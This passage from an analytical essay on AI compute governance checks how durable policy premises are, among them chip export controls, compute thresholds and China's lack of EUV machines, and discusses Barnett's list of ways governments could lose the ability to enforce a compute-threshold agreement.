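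The premise about export controls passes most of the six tests, since chips are physical and China needs years to replace them. But the controls worked only partly, mainly because Washington kept changing its rules and often did not know who the real buyers were. None of the tests covers whether the people who have to act on a premise will do so consistently. A seventh test for this would be reasonable, but it would require predicting what a government will do, which is harder than estimating how long a factory takes to build.

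Finally, the tests apply only to premises that somebody has stated. Early researchers largely overlooked high-bandwidth memory, which later became the main limit on Huawei's output. A list of assumptions like the Army's, including implicit ones, might have helped. The usual way to make one is to ask what else has to be true for the plan to work, and an engineer would have known that an AI chip is useless without fast memory.

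### Why the tests may fit the past too well

For the six statements with a clear result, 27 of the 30 definite answers in the table match that result. This is weaker evidence for the tests than it appears, because they come partly from the history they explain. Someone who already knows that the frontier premise held can also find reasons to rate it more generously, for example by calling data centers its physical cause.

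The test about fixed numbers sorts all six cases correctly on its own, and so does the test about slow replacement, so these cases give no reason to use six tests instead of one. With so few cases, a perfect result could also be a coincidence. There are 15 ways to choose two statements out of six, so a meaningless feature that marked two at random as weak would have a 1 in 15 chance of picking the two failures. Someone who tried ten unrelated features of this kind would have about a 50% chance of finding at least one that sorted every case correctly.

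Three of the cases are also related. Hwang's centralized hardware, Khan's chokepoint and the visibility of large clusters all held partly because advanced computing needs expensive equipment and large buildings. If they count as one case, only four remain, and the chance of a lucky match rises to one in six.

All of this happened during one era of deep learning. Every change of method since 2012 has kept neural networks trained on large numbers of parallel chips, so the premises have not been tested against a change in that basic approach. *The Closing Window* considers a completely new way of building AI that needs dramatically less compute, though it calls the idea speculative. In that case, the premise that chipmaking is concentrated might stay true but would no longer be important for governance, because controlling chipmaking would no longer control AI.

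Dewar and colleagues admitted a similar weakness in their own method. They wrote that nothing done in the short term could prove that a planning method works, and that following a single plan for years would not prove it either without a competing plan for comparison. They settled for asking whether planners found the method useful.

Predictions would be a fairer check on the six tests than history. The tests favor the claim that China will still depend on foreign EUV machines for its best chips in 2029. They count against the claim that the best Chinese open-weight models will trail American ones by about three months, since a single release can change that number, and against the claim that an unrevised 10^25 FLOP threshold will keep separating frontier developers from everyone else. If that threshold still works in 2030, or if Chinese factories mass-produce chips with their own EUV machines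 before then, the tests are a poor guide.

### What happens after a premise fails

Governments need to know how long a premise will last and whether anyone can restore it afterward. In *The Closing Window*, Peter Barnett of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute imagines an international agreement that bans training above a compute threshold. All large clusters would move into monitored data centers, governments would track new chips from the factory, and some research on better algorithms would be banned. He lists 15 ways governments could lose the ability to carry out such an agreement. He rates five as almost impossible to reverse, six as difficult to reverse, and four as reversible. The table lists the ones closest to the premises about compute.

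| What governments could lose | How hard it would be to reverse |
|---|---|
| The ability to find chips already sold | Difficult |
| The ability to track new chips, for example because more companies make them | Difficult |
| Monitoring that other countries trust | Reversible |
| The need for one large cluster, if developers learn to train across many small ones | Difficult |
| The need for a great deal of compute, through better algorithms or a new way of building AI | Almost impossible |
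| Other countries' willingness to accept inspections | Reversible |

The political conditions are the easiest to lose, but governments can restore them. The US government changed its policy on selling chips to China several times in 2025 and could do so again. Knowledge of a better algorithm, however, can't be withdrawn once it has spread. A government that protects only the conditions that look most fragile could therefore spend its effort on ones it could have restored later.

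The ratings are Barnett's judgment, and some are debatable. He thinks the spread of AI chips to many owners might be effectively irreversible, but that a government with enough political support could still recover chips from hidden facilities. However, hidden chips become a bigger problem over time. If the compute needed for a given capability falls sixfold a year, 1,000 chips can do after two years what would have taken 36,000 at the start.

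The greatest difficulty Barnett identifies is that these losses have no clear point of no return. Governments may learn only afterward that they have gone too far, so he advises them to act early. The lack of a clear threshold is a problem for assumption-based planning, which relies on signposts. Physical premises usually have good signposts, because a new chip factory or a working lithography machine is hard to miss. Progress in algorithms is much harder to see from outside, as Anthropic's disclosure of December 2026 showed.

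Acting early also has risks. Barnett recommends controls on chipmaking equipment to keep the supply chain concentrated, and fewer direct sales of AI chips to small buyers, who could rent from large cloud companies instead. Both would make chips easier to track, but would also give affected countries and companies a reason to look for alternatives. He concedes that a government with more modest aims, such as making companies report on their safety work, needs much less of this.

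### How long is long enough

The interview with Heim put a rough time limit on the whole approach. Wiblin worried that better algorithms would eventually let people train dangerous models on a home computer, at which point tracking every dangerous collection of chips would be impractical and invasive. The episode's summary put this "only a decade or two" away, and added that secrecy at the leading companies might delay it, but not for very long.

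It is too early to judge the forecast after only three and a half years, but the table shows what it requires. It lists how many years after mid-2023 a single H100 could train a given model in 100 days, if algorithms kept improving at a constant rate. The wait would be longer for most home computers, because their chips are slower than an H100, but better hardware would shorten it.

| Compute needed with the methods of 2023 | Algorithms improve 3x a year | Algorithms improve 6x a year |
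|---|---|---|
| 2×10^25 FLOP (GPT-4) | 7.9 years | 4.8 years |
| 10^28 FLOP | 13.5 years | 8.3 years |

A decade or two is a reasonable estimate if dangerous models need far more compute than GPT-4 and algorithms improve threefold a year. If they improve sixfold a year, it is too long in both rows. Heim was more hopeful, partly because the compute used for frontier models had quadrupled each year and he thought the compute requirement was falling more slowly. He may no longer be right, because Epoch AI estimates that frontier training compute grows fivefold a year, which is faster than a threefold gain in efficiency but slower than Ho and colleagues' central estimate of efficiency gains.

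Heim and Wiblin thought the only lasting defense after this period would be for governments and the police to have better AI than criminals and terrorists. They imagined AI systems that watch one another and respond faster than people can follow, and found the prospect "more terrifying than reassuring". In Dewar's terms, such a defense would be a hedge, which a government has to start preparing while the premises about compute still hold.

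A premise is durable enough for a policy if it will probably hold for as long as the policy takes to pass, take effect and do its job. The need for a great deal of compute could last for a decade, which would be long enough for a treaty that only has to gain five years but too short for a permanent ban on a dangerous capability.

The 10^26 threshold was not durable even by this modest standard. In the roughly 26 months between Biden's executive order and the day California's law took effect, the compute needed for a capability that first took 10^26 FLOP would have fallen to about 2×10^24 at the sixfold rate, or 9×10^24 at the threefold rate.

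China's lack of EUV machines is durable enough for some policies but not others. If it lasts until shortly after 2030, export licenses that take effect within months can rely on it for several years, but a plan to build monitoring into the world's AI chips would probably not be finished before then.
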